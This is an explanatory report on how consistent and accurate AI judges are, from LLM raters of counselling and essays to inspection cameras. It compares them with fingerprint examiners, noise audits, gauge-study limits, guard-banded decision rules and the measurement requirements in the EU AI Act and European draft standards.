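In their overall scores, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 made a worse error than leniency by ranking two versions of a counsellor in the opposite order from the experts. Both versions used GPT-4-turbo. One had a one-line instruction to be supportive, and the other had to follow a structured procedure, reflecting the client's words back twice before each question. The experts gave the structured version 3.22 and the one-line version 2.39. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 each scored the one-line version 0.47 points higher than the structured one, so anyone who relied on them would have chosen the worse counsellor.

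Gemini ranked the two versions in the same order as the experts, although it had the lowest ICC and the largest bias on overall quality. Consistency, score level and ranking are evidently separate properties, so a tester has to check each one.

The models' written reasons suggest that they went wrong by often rewarding a respectful tone, tidy structure and quick movement towards a plan, while the experts objected to premature advice and shallow responses to emotion. A model can score politeness consistently because it is a stable feature of a transcript, as length is of an essay.

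The study also includes cases close to the constant judge. Gemini gave an overall score of 5 in all 18 of its runs on one set of six sessions. These scores had no repeat error, but they gave no information about which session in the set was best.

The experts are an imperfect reference. They had no joint training, and their ICC of 0.79 for change talk is for the average of all 15. For an average of nine, a typical number per session, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.69. Even if the stable part of Gemini's scores tracked the truth perfectly, its single-run scores would then correlate with the panel's average at only about √(0.94 × 0.69) = 0.81. The panel is barely usable as a reference for sustain talk, probably because the simulated clients resisted so little that the counsellors had nothing to soften.

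### Right order, wrong level

The consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC can show whether a judge gets the order right, the level right or both. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports both forms for four judge models, which newer models have since replaced. For each of 1,000 mental-health conversations, the judges and three people with psychiatric training rated ten replies, nine from language models and one from a human. The table shows the range of each ICC across the four judges for three of the seven qualities rated.

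| Quality | Order (consistency ICC) | Level (agreement ICC) | Average bias, in points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

On empathy, the judges ranked the chatbots much as the experts did but scored them far too generously. GPT-4o's scores averaged 4.78, against the experts' 3.96. This bias is harmless if a clinic only wants to pick the most empathetic chatbot, but if the clinic requires a score of at least 4.5, using GPT-4o's scores would mean approving chatbots that the experts would reject. The clinic could subtract the bias, but only after paying experts to rate enough replies to measure it.

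Safety has the smallest bias of the three but the worst agreement on order. Badawi and colleagues suggest that the models lack the necessary expertise. A simpler explanation is that the experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, which left little difference to detect. With so few chatbots, the estimates are also very uncertain. One safety ICC has a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.87.

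These ICCs compare each chatbot's average over the 1,000 conversations, so they can't show whether a judge would notice a single dangerous reply. A hospital that wants to screen individual replies would need to test the judge on individual replies.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found a similar pattern when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored interpretations of interviews with teachers. Its scores broadly rose and fell with the human ratings but differed substantially in size. The researchers recommend using such judges to eliminate weak models, not to replace human judgment.

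### Fingerprints

Fingerprint researchers can collect prints themselves, so they know whether two came from the same finger. But an examiner may also call a comparison inconclusive, and that decision has no known right answer because there is no outside standard for how much detail is enough to reach a conclusion.

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) had 72 examiners each rejudge 25 pairs of prints they had judged about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated about 90% of their match decisions and about 90% of their non-match decisions. Most changes were to or from "inconclusive" or a similar category. Examiners repeated 92% of the matches they had rated easy or of medium difficulty, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult.

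The examiners repeated their mistakes much less often. In four cases, an examiner who had wrongly declared a match saw the same pair again, and none repeated the error. Examiners who had wrongly ruled out a true match did so again in 68 of 226 cases (30%). Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made the same mistake 19% of the time. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025), a later study of 156 examiners, found that second examiners repeated none of the false matches and 15% of the wrong exclusions.

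A second look is a check on accuracy for these examiners, but it may not be for a vision model. Re-running a deterministic model on the same two images would repeat all its mistakes.

Ulery and colleagues use other examiners' decisions as a substitute where no right answer exists. That is reasonable when nothing better is available, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the whole profession were too willing to declare a match, the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

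### The noise audit

Organisations can measure disagreement without knowing the right answer. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a way to do this, the noise audit, in their 2021 book *Noise*. The organisation gives the same realistic cases to several people who do the same job, has them answer independently and looks at how much the answers vary.

*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that at one insurance company the median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters settling the same claim. Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by 55% of their average. When 828 executives were asked how much variation to expect in expert judgments, their median answer was 10%.

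A noise audit resembles a gauge study with people as the operators. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book's ideas to cancer radiotherapy, describes two components of noise. Level noise is the difference between generally strict and lenient judges, and it resembles the operator component in a gauge study. Pattern noise is how judges differ on particular cases. It resembles the part-by-operator interaction, but it also includes passing influences such as mood and fatigue. As in a gauge study, only repeat judgments can separate those influences from lasting differences of opinion.

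### Is disagreement error or information?

Kahneman and Sibony treat disagreement between professionals as error. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony argues that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. The remedy is to collect independent judgments and average them. The case for averaging doesn't depend entirely on there being a right answer, because a prison sentence shouldn't depend on which judge happened to be free. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary by the book's authors, cites a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

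Figures from real caseloads need more careful interpretation than those from an audit. UChicago News mentions one judge who admitted 5% of asylum seekers and another who admitted 88%. The two judges presumably heard different applicants, so some of the gap could reflect real differences between cases, but it is probably too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

The opposing view is that disagreement is evidence about the question. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute variation among fingerprint examiners to individual thresholds for reaching a decision. If six examiners in ten declare a match and four call the pair inconclusive, the split shows that the pair is near the boundary between the two, and reporting only the majority verdict hides this.

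Averaging can also produce a mark that nobody would defend. If half the examiners give an unconventional essay a 2 for ignoring the question and half give it a 6 for originality, the average is 4. According to an Econlib review, the book attributes most noise to how judges treat particular cases rather than to general strictness. Some of that noise could be reasoned disagreement. Kahneman accepts a version of this point, telling Nesterak that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical.

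Repeat judgments can help show which view applies. If an examiner gives the same essay a 2 in March and a 6 in June, a difference in values between examiners can't explain the change. On fingerprints from different fingers, examiners disagreed with themselves about 70% as often as they disagreed with each other, so most of the disagreement there did not come from settled differences of opinion. In the counselling study, the low ICC for a single expert could reflect either inconsistency or different ideas of good counselling, and a second round of ratings would have helped to distinguish them.

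Averaging is the right way to handle disagreement that comes from people contradicting themselves, but someone has to decide how to settle the disagreement that remains. An exam board, for example, can decide how much originality counts and write it into the marking scheme, so that a pupil's mark no longer depends on the examiner's taste. Until it does, the most accurate reference for the unconventional essay is a record of how the examiners split.

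### The same mistake in every case

Replacing many human judges with one model changes how errors combine. Suppose 100 examiners mark 100 essays each. Their strictness varies with a standard deviation of half a mark, but is right on average. An AI judge that marks every essay half a point too low has the same mean squared error, 0.25. But the examiners' errors largely cancel in the national average, which will typically be off by 0.05 marks, while the AI judge's average will be off by 0.5.

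Even when examiners' errors cancel out on average, the pupil who got the strict examiner still gets too low a mark. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that Kahneman makes the same point about insurance. If one quote is too low and another too high, the insurer has made two mistakes. It loses money on the first policy and may lose the customer on the second.

Variety among human judges helps people who get another chance. Suppose each of ten employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, and it consistently misjudges one good applicant in five, those applicants are rejected everywhere, and applying again won't help. An appeal that goes back to the same model has the same problem.

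Human errors aren't fully independent either. The fingerprint examiners wrongly excluded about 9% of true matches, but a second examiner would repeat such an error 19% of the time, about twice the rate expected if errors were independent. The second examiner would still catch about four in five of these mistakes. A panel of different language models is a weaker safeguard than the same number of independent judges would be, because the models' errors overlap so much.

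A uniform error can at least be easier to find and correct. An exam board would have to retrain 100 examiners one by one, but it could measure one model's average bias on a few hundred essays with trusted marks and adjust every result at once. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Sibony calls the risk of biased algorithms very serious, but argues for correcting those algorithms instead of rejecting all algorithms.

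Kahneman told Contagious' *Expert Perspectives* that the main advantage of rules and algorithms is that they are free of noise. That is true of a fixed formula, but a language-model judge can have both run-to-run noise and a bias that affects every case. An organisation that adopts one may not even get the consistency it hoped for.

A single correction also works only if the bias is constant, so the board would have to compare the judge with the panel separately for long essays, short essays, and any other group where it suspects the bias differs.

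Even without trusted marks, the board can pad 50 essays with repetition and have the judge mark both versions of each in new sessions. If the padded versions get higher marks, the judge rewards length. The examiners only have to agree that padding doesn't improve an essay, not on what mark each essay deserves.

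## How much variation is acceptable?

The acceptable amount of variation depends on what someone will do with the result, so it is better to start from the decision than from a fixed limit on a ratio. Most people use a fixed limit, but the limits differ a great deal between fields. Health researchers often call an ICC just above 0.90 excellent, yet the same figure would fail the carmakers' limit for a gauge.

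### The usual limits on one scale

AIAG generally accepts a gauge ratio under 10%. Between 10% and 30%, the system may be good enough for some uses, depending on how important the measurement is and what a better gauge or a repair would cost. The customer should approve its use in this range. AIAG considers anything over 30% unacceptable. Minitab's *Is my measurement system acceptable?* expresses the same limits as 1% and 9% of variance.

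General Motors developed the gauge study in the 1960s. AIAG took it over in 1989, according to Wheeler. SAS's *Average and Range Method* reproduces a version of the limits that was in print by 1991. That version splits the middle band in two, with 11% to 20% "adequate" and 21% to 30% "marginally acceptable".

Researchers who study human raters have their own conventions for acceptable variation. Under one common scheme, an ICC below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 is good and anything higher is excellent. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80. AIAG's rule of thumb for kappa is that values above 0.75 show good to excellent agreement and values below 0.40 show poor agreement.

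The table puts these limits on one scale by treating each coefficient as an ICC. This is approximate for alpha and kappa, which equal the ICC only in some cases.

| Limit | ICC | Gauge ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge generally acceptable | 0.99 | 10% |
| Gauge unacceptable beyond this | 0.91 | 30% |
| ICC "excellent" | 0.90 | 32% |
| Alpha reliable | 0.80 | 45% |
| ICC "good", kappa "good to excellent" | 0.75 | 50% |
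| Alpha good enough for tentative conclusions | 0.667 | 58% |
| ICC "moderate" | 0.50 | 71% |
| Kappa "poor" below this | 0.40 | 77% |

Every limit for human raters is looser than the loosest one for gauges. One likely reason is that researchers often want the average of a large group, where random errors mostly cancel, while a factory has to accept or reject each part. An AI system that fails a pupil or flags a scan is also deciding individual cases.

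Few published results for language models would meet the factory's standard. Claude Haiku 4.5's ICC of 0.98 for safety scores corresponds to a gauge ratio of 14%, which is conditionally acceptable, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini had ratios of 48% and 65%. These figures are too favourable because they leave out reproducibility. Across models from seven companies, the gauge ratio was 81%.

### Wheeler's objection

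The statistician Donald Wheeler has criticised AIAG's method for decades. He presented most of his argument to an AIAG group in 1992 and recalls that they "gave me a award and changed very little". *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study* (Wheeler, 2021) describes fundamental problems that still nobody had corrected.

One complaint is that AIAG's percentages don't add up to 100%, so they make measurement error look like a larger part of the total than it is. In a typical example, *What is Gage R&R?* (Statistics By Jim) attributes 89.3% of the variance to the parts and 10.7% to measurement, and concludes that the system is unacceptable because 10.7% exceeds the 9% limit.

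Wheeler prefers to ask how well a factory can still detect a change in its process. Measurement error adds scatter to the readings, which makes a real shift smaller relative to the scatter by a factor of the square root of the ICC. In the example, that factor is √0.893 = 0.945, so a shift of three process standard deviations equals about 2.8 standard deviations of the readings. A control chart, which plots readings over time and flags any that are more than three standard deviations from the usual average, would detect that shift within ten readings more than 99% of the time.

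On this basis, Wheeler sorts measuring systems into four classes. The first class starts at an ICC of 0.80, equivalent to a gauge ratio of 45%, so it includes the system that failed AIAG's limit. SPC for Excel's *Acceptance Criteria for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* makes the same point with a gauge ratio of 32% and says never to use AIAG's limits. SAS applies Wheeler's method to a data set with an ICC of 0.93 and also gets "First Class". The equivalent gauge ratio is 26%, which would be a conditional pass under AIAG's limits.

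In the comments on Wheeler's article, a reader who defended AIAG's method objected that Wheeler offers no way to judge a gauge against a specification. The objection is right when the gauge is used to sort individual parts. If the weld cameras were at the bottom of Wheeler's first class, their error would be 0.48 mm instead of 0.30 mm, and they would reject a good 45.7 mm weld 26% of the time. Wheeler's classes therefore suit a hospital that wants to know whether its scans are getting worse overall, but not one that has to decide about each patient.

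### What fixed limits are good for

A common limit makes suppliers easier to compare. According to AIAG (2003), Chrysler, Ford and General Motors wrote a joint manual because their separate guidelines and formats placed extra demands on suppliers. A reader of Wheeler's 2021 article said that suppliers' customers want AIAG's figures, but a supplier can easily report Wheeler's alongside them.

AIAG itself says that using the limits alone to accept or reject a system is not an acceptable practice. The gauge ratio is only an estimate, and the weld cameras' interval of about 26% to 61% includes values on both sides of the limit. AIAG also warns that a supplier facing a strict limit may be tempted to remove real sources of variation from the study. A vendor of a language-model judge could do this by testing a single prompt with a fixed seed. But according to a semiconductor engineer who replied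 to Wheeler, auditors often insist on AIAG's methods even though the manual calls them guidelines.

The comparison also fails if suppliers choose their own cases, because every ratio in the table improves when the cases are more varied. Suppose a judge scores essays from 1 to 10 with an error of 0.60 points. It will meet the 30% limit if the essays' true scores have a standard deviation of at least 1.9 points. Meeting the 10% limit would require a standard deviation of 6.0, but the largest possible on this scale is 4.5. A certifier who wants to compare suppliers therefore has to give them all the same essays. Even then, the limit won't show how many pupils get the wrong verdict.

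### Starting from the decision

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60 and an AI judge's marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of 3 points. An essay's long-run mean is the average mark it would get over very many runs. The table shows how often essays that ought to pass would fail, and how often two runs on the same essay would give different verdicts.

| Long-run mean | One run fails | Two runs disagree | Average of nine fails | Two averages disagree |
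|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 37% | 47% | 16% | 27% |
| 62 | 25% | 38% | 2% | 4% |
| 65 | 5% | 9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 70 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The same 3 points of error are harmless for an essay at 70 and serious for one at 62, so the number of wrong verdicts depends on how many pupils are near the pass mark. If the pupils' long-run means are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the gauge ratio is 29% whatever the average score. But a single run gives about 8% of pupils the wrong verdict when the average is 65, and only about 1.4% when it is 80. An exam board can set a limit on the percentage of wrong verdicts and then work out how much error it can tolerate.

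Averaging nine runs reduces the standard deviation from 3 points to 1, but only if the runs are independent and nothing else causes error. Suppose that the choice of prompt and model also shifts an essay's mark, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that 62 is now the essay's average mark over all reasonable prompts and models.

| Design | Standard deviation | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
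| One run | 3.6 | 29% |
| Nine runs, one prompt and model | 2.2 | 19% |
| 1,000 runs, one prompt and model | 2.0 | 16% |
| Three runs with each of three prompts and models | 1.5 | 10% |

Nine runs spread over three combinations of prompt and model are better than a thousand runs of one.

Jiang and Yang study how measurement error affects later decisions, such as whether to release a product or adjust a machine. They found that people often estimate the error once and then treat the estimate as exact. The exam board would be doing this if it estimated its standard deviation of 3 points from ten runs of one essay and treated that figure as exact. The 95% confidence interval would be about 2.1 to 5.5 points, so the essay at 62 might fail between 17% and 36% of the time. With 100 runs, the range of failure rates would narrow to 22% to 28%.

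Jiang and Yang recommend recording with each estimate how it was obtained, how uncertain it is and the conditions in which it applies. They also found much more research on how measurement error distorts statistics than on whether acting on those statistics improves results. The calculations above are sound if their assumptions hold, but a board would still have to check its verdicts for errors by comparing them with trusted marks.

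### Guard bands and referral

A decision rule turns a measured value and its uncertainty into a verdict. The main guide is JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also publishes as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It describes three kinds of rule.

Under simple acceptance, an essay passes if its measured mark is at least 60. For a mark very close to 60, the chance of a wrong verdict can be as high as 50%. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, explains that simple acceptance is a valid decision rule only if it is combined with a limit on the uncertainty. In one rule for checking measuring instruments, the expanded uncertainty (twice the standard uncertainty) must be no more than a third of the largest permitted error.

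Under guarded acceptance, the limit for passing is stricter than the real limit, and the gap is called a guard band. A common choice is a guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty, which would be 6 points for the exam. Only essays marked 66 or higher would then pass, and an essay whose long-run mean was just below 60 would pass at most 2.3% of the time. For the welds, with an upper limit of 46 mm and an expanded uncertainty of 0.70 mm, the station would accept nothing above 45.3 mm.

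This also makes the opposite mistake much more common. An essay with a long-run mean of 62 would fail 91% of the time, compared with 25% under simple acceptance.

Guarded rejection moves the limit the other way, for cases where taking action against a person should require clear evidence. OIML's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h and a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only when the radar measures 107 km/h or more.

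An exam board can combine the two rules. Essays marked 66 or higher pass, those below 54 fail, and a human examiner marks those in the referral zone in between. The second edition of the guide from Eurachem, a network of European chemistry laboratories, added rules that allow conditional or inconclusive results. Food laboratories already work this way when they screen animals for the steroid nandrolone. In OIML's example, the legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre. The laboratory measures ten samples of known concentration, finds a standard deviation of 0.20, and sends any sample that reads 2.37 or more for a confirmatory test.

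Referral creates more work for examiners when many essays score near the limit. If the average score is 65, examiners would have to mark about 39% of the essays. If it is 80, they would mark only 8%. Averaging nine runs would narrow the referral zone to between 58 and 62 and cut the 39% to about 14%, if run-to-run variation were the only source of error. A board that ignored the effect of the prompt and model would make the zone too narrow and miss many of the essays that most needed an examiner.

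Guard bands also work only if someone has corrected any known bias. If a judge gave every essay 6 points too many, the bias would use up the whole guard band. Essays that deserved only 60 would have a long-run mean of 66, and half of them would pass.

### Human agreement as the pass mark

It seems natural to accept an AI judge if it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Testing companies have long used a version of this rule for essays. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list three widely used criteria that date from 2012:

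- Quadratic weighted kappa, or the correlation, between the machine's and a human's scores should be at least 0.70.
- The machine's kappa with a human should be less than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans.
- The machine's average should differ from the humans' average by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The reasoning behind 0.70 is that its square is 0.49, so the machine's scores account for about half of the variance. Texas Education Agency (2024) used the same kappa and difference in averages, and exact agreement, to evaluate the scoring of its state tests.

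The main objection is that the standard is only as strict as the human raters are consistent. In the counselling study, a single expert's ICC for empathy was 0.20, equivalent to a gauge ratio of 89%. An AI judge that matched this would meet the standard but still be too inconsistent to decide who passes a course.

A good AI judge can also fall short of the 0.70 threshold because human raters agree poorly with each other. Suppose the true quality of the essays has a variance of 1 and each human rating adds an error variance of 1, so two human raters have a kappa of 0.50. An AI judge that predicts true quality with a mean squared error of only 0.2 has a kappa of about 0.57 with a single human, which is higher than the humans' 0.50 but well below 0.70.

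Casabianca and colleagues, who work at the American testing organisation ETS, studied a statistic that avoids this problem. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) compares the machine with the average rating an essay would get from all possible human raters:

PRMSE = 1 − machine's mean squared error ÷ variance of true human scores

For the judge above, this is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.80. Testers can estimate it if two people have rated at least some of the essays, because the raters' disagreement shows how much of the machine's apparent error comes from the humans. A machine can also do well on other statistics but poorly on PRMSE. One test item had a kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

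To find a sensible limit, Casabianca and colleagues deliberately worsened the machine scores for one writing question in a school English test taken by 11,532 pupils. On the full test of 32 questions, even the worst scores left 97% of pupils at the same performance level as human scoring did. On a test cut to 16 questions, where the writing question counted for more, that figure fell from 99% to 90% as the scores got worse. The researchers suggest a minimum of 0.70 for PRMSE (proportional reduction in mean squared error). Between 0.70 and about 0.95, they would also consider the consequences for the pupil and how much the machine's score contributes to the total.

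Using PRMSE still means taking human opinion as the truth, and its value can be high even when the machine has a modest bias. In the experiment, PRMSE fell very little until the shift in the machine's average became large, so a tester has to check the average separately.

In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper from England's exams regulator, Ofqual, Williamson (2026) notes that two examiners may disagree simply because they have different quirks, but a machine can also differ from examiners systematically, for example by being more sensitive to spelling. If that difference affects some groups of pupils more than others, an AI judge would be less fair than a second examiner with the same agreement rate. Williamson also reports that ETS generally sets no single threshold for these statistics in its current guidance, and expects a justification for the threshold each test uses.

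Human agreement is a reasonable minimum where people already judge well. Where they don't, the board should first improve the marking scheme or use a panel's average mark as its reference.

### Stakes, reversibility and appeal

AIAG accepts a gauge ratio of up to 30% for a room thermostat, because people will still be comfortable, while a laboratory may need much better temperature control. German carmakers have made this idea a formal rule. Quality Magazine's *The new VDA Volume 5* explains that the 2021 edition of VDA 5 sorts measurements by the consequences and probability of a wrong decision. In the high-risk class, a factory must report the uncertainty and apply a guard band. For tyre pressure during car shipping, it can estimate the uncertainty from the gauge's specification without an experiment.

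An exam board can do something similar by comparing costs. It should refer an essay to a human examiner if the chance of a wrong verdict, multiplied by the cost of one, is more than the cost of the review. For example, if a review costs £10 and the examiner is always right, the board should refer any essay for which that product is more than £10.

| Cost of a wrong verdict | Refer if the chance of error exceeds | Referral zone |
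|---|---|---|
| £20 | 50% | none |
| £200 | 5% | 55 to 65 |
| £1,000 | 1% | 53 to 67 |

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the limit should move. If wrongly licensing an electrician does nine times as much harm as wrongly failing one, the examiners should be at least 90% sure that a candidate deserves to pass before they pass them. With the same error of 3 points and no referral, that means raising the pass mark from 60 to about 64.

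The harm a mistake does also depends on whether anyone can undo it. A factory that sets rejected welds aside for a second look can tolerate far more false rejections than one that scraps them immediately. Passing a cracked weld is harder to undo, because the car may be on the road before anyone finds out. Williamson applies a similar principle to marking, where an AI system that is the only marker needs stronger evidence than one that checks a human's marks.

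Appeals can justify a looser limit, but they mostly correct wrongful fails, since few people appeal against a pass. The board should allow for appeals in its limit only if someone independent of the judge decides them. If the board runs the same judge again instead, an essay with a long-run mean of 62 has only a 6% chance of failing twice, but one appeal also raises the chance of passing from 25% to 44% for an essay at 58, which ought to fail. Pupils who know how to appeal would gain an advantage that has nothing to do with their essays, while a pupil whom the judge consistently marks too low would gain little.

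## What do present standards require, and what would a certificate have to state?

Anyone who wants to certify an AI system's repeatability today has to write most of the requirements themselves. Germany's guideline for accepting inspection cameras and Europe's draft AI standards, which define dozens of accuracy measures, mainly concern whether verdicts are right, not whether the system would give the same verdict again. The draft that comes closest to covering repeatability requires testers to change the conditions, but not to repeat a judgment under the same ones.

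### Acceptance tests for inspection cameras

A factory buying a camera that measures parts can ask for its measurement uncertainty. The Association of German Engineers (VDI, 2017) notes in Part 3 of guideline 2632 that no such established figure exists for a camera that only sorts parts into classes, such as sound and cracked. Because these systems vary too much for one general scheme, the guideline suggests procedures and typical examples that buyers and suppliers can adapt.

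Part 3.1, from VDI (2020), describes four ways to run the acceptance test. Two use only the verdicts. One of these uses a set of sample parts, and the other is a hypothesis test with a sampling plan that fixes in advance how many parts to test and how many mistakes to allow. The remaining two also use the quantities behind the verdict, such as the measured length of a crack, so they can reveal when a system barely separates good parts from bad ones.

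The test parts can come from current production or from a catalogue of samples whose correct class is known. Suppose a factory wants to be 95% confident that a station misses fewer than 1% of cracked welds.

| Misses allowed | Cracked welds needed | Chance that a station with a true miss rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

If one weld in 100 is cracked, the factory would need about 30,000 welds from current production to get 299 cracked ones, and someone would have to check every weld by a better method. A catalogue can contain 299 cracked welds from the start, but somebody chose which cracks to keep, and they may be larger or cleaner than those in current production.

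Current production is better for measuring false rejections, because sound welds are plentiful and are inspected amid the line's real dirt and glare. A factory could use the catalogue to measure missed defects and a few days' production to measure false rejections. To measure repeatability as well, it would have to load at least some of the welds twice.

VDI restricts the methods in Part 3.1 to systems whose classification limits stay constant, so the methods don't suit a camera that keeps learning while it inspects parts.

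### What the AI Act asks

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical thresholds, but it requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology authorities among others.

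"Consistently" refers here to the level of performance, not to the verdict on a particular case. Suppose an essay judge passes or fails the same 1,000 essays in June and in November and gets 95% of the verdicts right each time, but makes its mistakes on different essays. Its accuracy is consistent, but its verdicts on 100 essays have changed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include marking exams and screening job applicants. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

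A camera that checks welds may not be high-risk. The 2026 regulation limits the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It excludes systems that serve only quality control unrelated to safety. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, if two vendors sold the same camera, one for finding dangerous cracks and the other for keeping welds uniform, only the first vendor's could be a safety component.

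### The European drafts

CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, are writing harmonised standards that companies can follow to show that they meet the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), known as prEN 18281, is the draft standard for computer vision. According to its scope statement, the metrics are "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and don't guarantee stable performance in all conditions of use. A good score therefore can't be treated as evidence of repeatability.

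The table of contents lists 39 evaluation methods, from the F1-score to measures of how well a system tracks moving objects. None has a title that refers to repeated images of the same object. An annex called "Regularity Measures for Image Transformations" may be more relevant, but it is informative, so following it is optional.

One binding sentence requires the computation of every metric to be "fully reproducible". This could mislead a buyer, because it covers only the arithmetic. Two testers with the same images and outputs should calculate the same score, but they don't have to take the photographs again. For example, testers who report calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, must state how many groups they sorted the predictions into.

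When one class is much more common than another, testers must also use a correction such as balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the separate classes. This would help with rare failures, because a station that passes every weld would score 50%, however few welds are cracked.

For robustness, CEN-CENELEC's draft refers to prEN 18229-2, but that reference is out of date because Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg in July, gives the subject of Part 2 as transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, shows that work on Part 4, about accuracy, and Part 5, about robustness, began on 4 August 2026. It lists no draft of either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the planned scope of Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector.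 Parts 4 and 5 are the closest to Article 15, and work on them has barely started with a year left before the article begins to apply.

The vision draft is further along. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* shows that it entered the enquiry stage, when drafts go out for comment, on 19 March 2026, and gives 3 March 2027 as the publication date. The draft depends on ISO/IEC 4213 for classification metrics, and ISO lists that standard as a draft at the enquiry stage too.

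The draft standard for language systems is ISO/IEC DIS 23282. According to StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI*, its purpose is to measure the quality of a system's results. The contents page in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists automated metrics, procedures for human evaluation, and methods for tasks from translation to answering questions. None of the section titles is about repeated runs of the same input or marking essays, but a rule on repeats could still appear under "requirements for test data" or in the part on human evaluation. DIN accepted comments on the draft until 4 November 2026.

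CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. When a standard skips the vote, comments from the enquiry wait for the next version, so a request for repeated measurements at that stage would come too late for the first edition.

The only published standard for the Act is EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of high-risk providers, including governance, documentation and control over the system's lifecycle. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force to 14 October. A vendor could follow the standard, document every release and still sell an essay judge with a large run-to-run error. A good quality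 system should make someone check for such an error, but a buyer can't infer its size from the vendor's compliance with the standard.

### The draft on robustness

The ISO/IEC document closest to a gauge study is 24029-3 (2025), a draft on using statistics to test the robustness of neural networks. It defines stability as the ability to give the same output when the input changes in specified ways, called perturbations. One example for a vision system is a change in lighting during daylight hours.

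Developers must specify the perturbations and how they will measure robustness. They should describe how strong each perturbation is and how much it varies. They must set thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. They then test each perturbation separately wherever possible, followed by meaningful combinations. Testing combinations would catch a weld camera that works under dim light or tilt alone but fails when both occur together.

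The draft gives no numbers for the lighting or the thresholds. One vendor could dim the lamp by 5% and allow one verdict in ten to change, while another could dim it by half and allow one in a hundred. Both could conform if they justified their choices. That flexibility is reasonable in a document that covers every kind of neural network, but it means a buyer would learn very little from "conforms to 24029-3" without the test conditions and results.

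ISO/IEC offers several ways to measure the effect of a perturbation. One is the drop in performance, which can stay small when new mistakes and new corrections cancel out. Another, the targeted test, counts every changed verdict and doesn't require the correct answers, so it is the better choice for measuring repeatability.

ISO/IEC describes a targeted test that uses pairs of test data differing only in the condition of interest, such as a weld in normal light and the same weld in dim light. It doesn't require pairs in which nothing changes, so the test lacks a baseline. If 8 verdicts in 100 change when the light dims, but 6 in 100 change between two photographs taken in the same light, most of the problem is ordinary repeat error, which better lighting won't fix. Without the second figure, the dim light would seem to be at fault.

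The pass rule also compares the measured failure rate with the threshold and makes no allowance for a small sample. If one of 50 verdicts changes, the measured rate is 2%, which passes a 5% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 11%.

The optional examples include running a model repeatedly on the same input. One such method is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the model on each pass to estimate the model's uncertainty. This can't replace a second photograph, because every pass uses the same image.

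### Medical devices in the United States

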